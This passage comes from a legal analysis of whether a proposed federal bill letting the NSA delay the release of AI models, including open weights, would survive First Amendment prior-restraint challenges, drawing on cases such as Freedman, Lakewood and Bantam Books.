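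If *Freedman* applied in full, the bill as reported would probably fail the requirements on who bears the burden of proof and who must go to court, and its 60-day maximum would be doubtful. Under *Littleton*, the bill could leave it to the developer to sue, but the court would have to decide promptly. Under *Thomas*, the bill would have a good chance of being upheld if it gave the NSA definite standards and the developer an effective way to challenge a recommendation.

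Congress could fix the procedures fairly easily. It might give the agency 30 days to clear a model or ask a court to block its release, put the burden of proof on the agency, and give the judge 14 more days to rule. In this example the hold would end by July 15 unless the judge extended it. The judge could read classified evidence in private, as Judge Warren did in *The Progressive*.

Even with better procedures, the agency would have to show that the First Amendment does not protect what it wants to stop. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, where the publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals. Some weapons instructions might similarly lose protection, but most of a model's other answers would not. The agency would therefore be more likely to get an order requiring a safeguard for certain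 answers than one keeping the whole model off the market.

### Changing the terms

Without a deadline, the bill would be much easier to challenge. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's law partly because it allowed open-ended delay, and even a court applying intermediate scrutiny would ask why testing needed unlimited time. A court can sometimes read a deadline into a federal statute, as the Supreme Court did for customs seizures in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), but it would be less willing to do so if Congress had deliberately left the deadline out.

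A vague standard would be open to challenge even under the lenient rule for parks. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks or set any terms he thought necessary, because he could use that discretion to punish critics without admitting it. An AI statute that let officials delay any model "contrary to national security" would create the same risk. Officials could delay a company's model because its chief executive had criticized the president, and a judge would have no clear standard for reviewing the decision. A statute would be safer if it listed the dangerous tasks and stated how much help a model must give with them to justify a delay.

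Review of political content would probably be unconstitutional however short the delay. If reviewers refused to clear a model until it described a president's record more favorably, they would be suppressing a viewpoint, and a firm deadline or a quick hearing would not cure that. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court would not let Florida make a newspaper print replies from candidates it had criticized. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* warns that if chatbot answers had no First Amendment protection, officials' ideological preferences could shape what people read. Existing law would still offer some protection in that case, because the Court held in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) that the government may not favor one side even when it regulates categories of speech that it could ban entirely.

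It is harder to predict how a court would rule on a hold on open weights. Posting a file for anyone to download looks more like publishing an article than running a hosted service does, so *Bernstein* and *The Progressive* are closer precedents. The government would rely on *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2015), in which a Texas judge declined to suspend a rule requiring federal approval before a company posted files for 3D-printing guns. An appeals court affirmed the next year without deciding the First Amendment question.

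The government's practical reasons are stronger for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The delay before an upload may be the only chance to prevent the harm, which would be irreparable in the ordinary sense of the word Stewart used. A hold on open weights could therefore be easier to justify, even if it burdens publication more directly.

That justification would weaken if an equally capable model were already available. The injunction against The Progressive became useless when another newspaper printed the information, and a hold on one developer's weights would achieve little if a foreign company had posted similar weights. EFF argued along these lines about Mythos, saying that other models were catching up to it.

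The government might also ask for a delay without issuing an order. Before the June directive, officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause its release, an official told Axios, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the current framework is "voluntary" in name only.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) is the main precedent for challenging government pressure to delay a release. A Rhode Island commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it disliked and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the Court treated the system as an unlawful prior restraint. A developer could use the case if officials threatened it for refusing to delay a launch. If officials only asked and the developer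 agreed, there would probably be no restraint to challenge.
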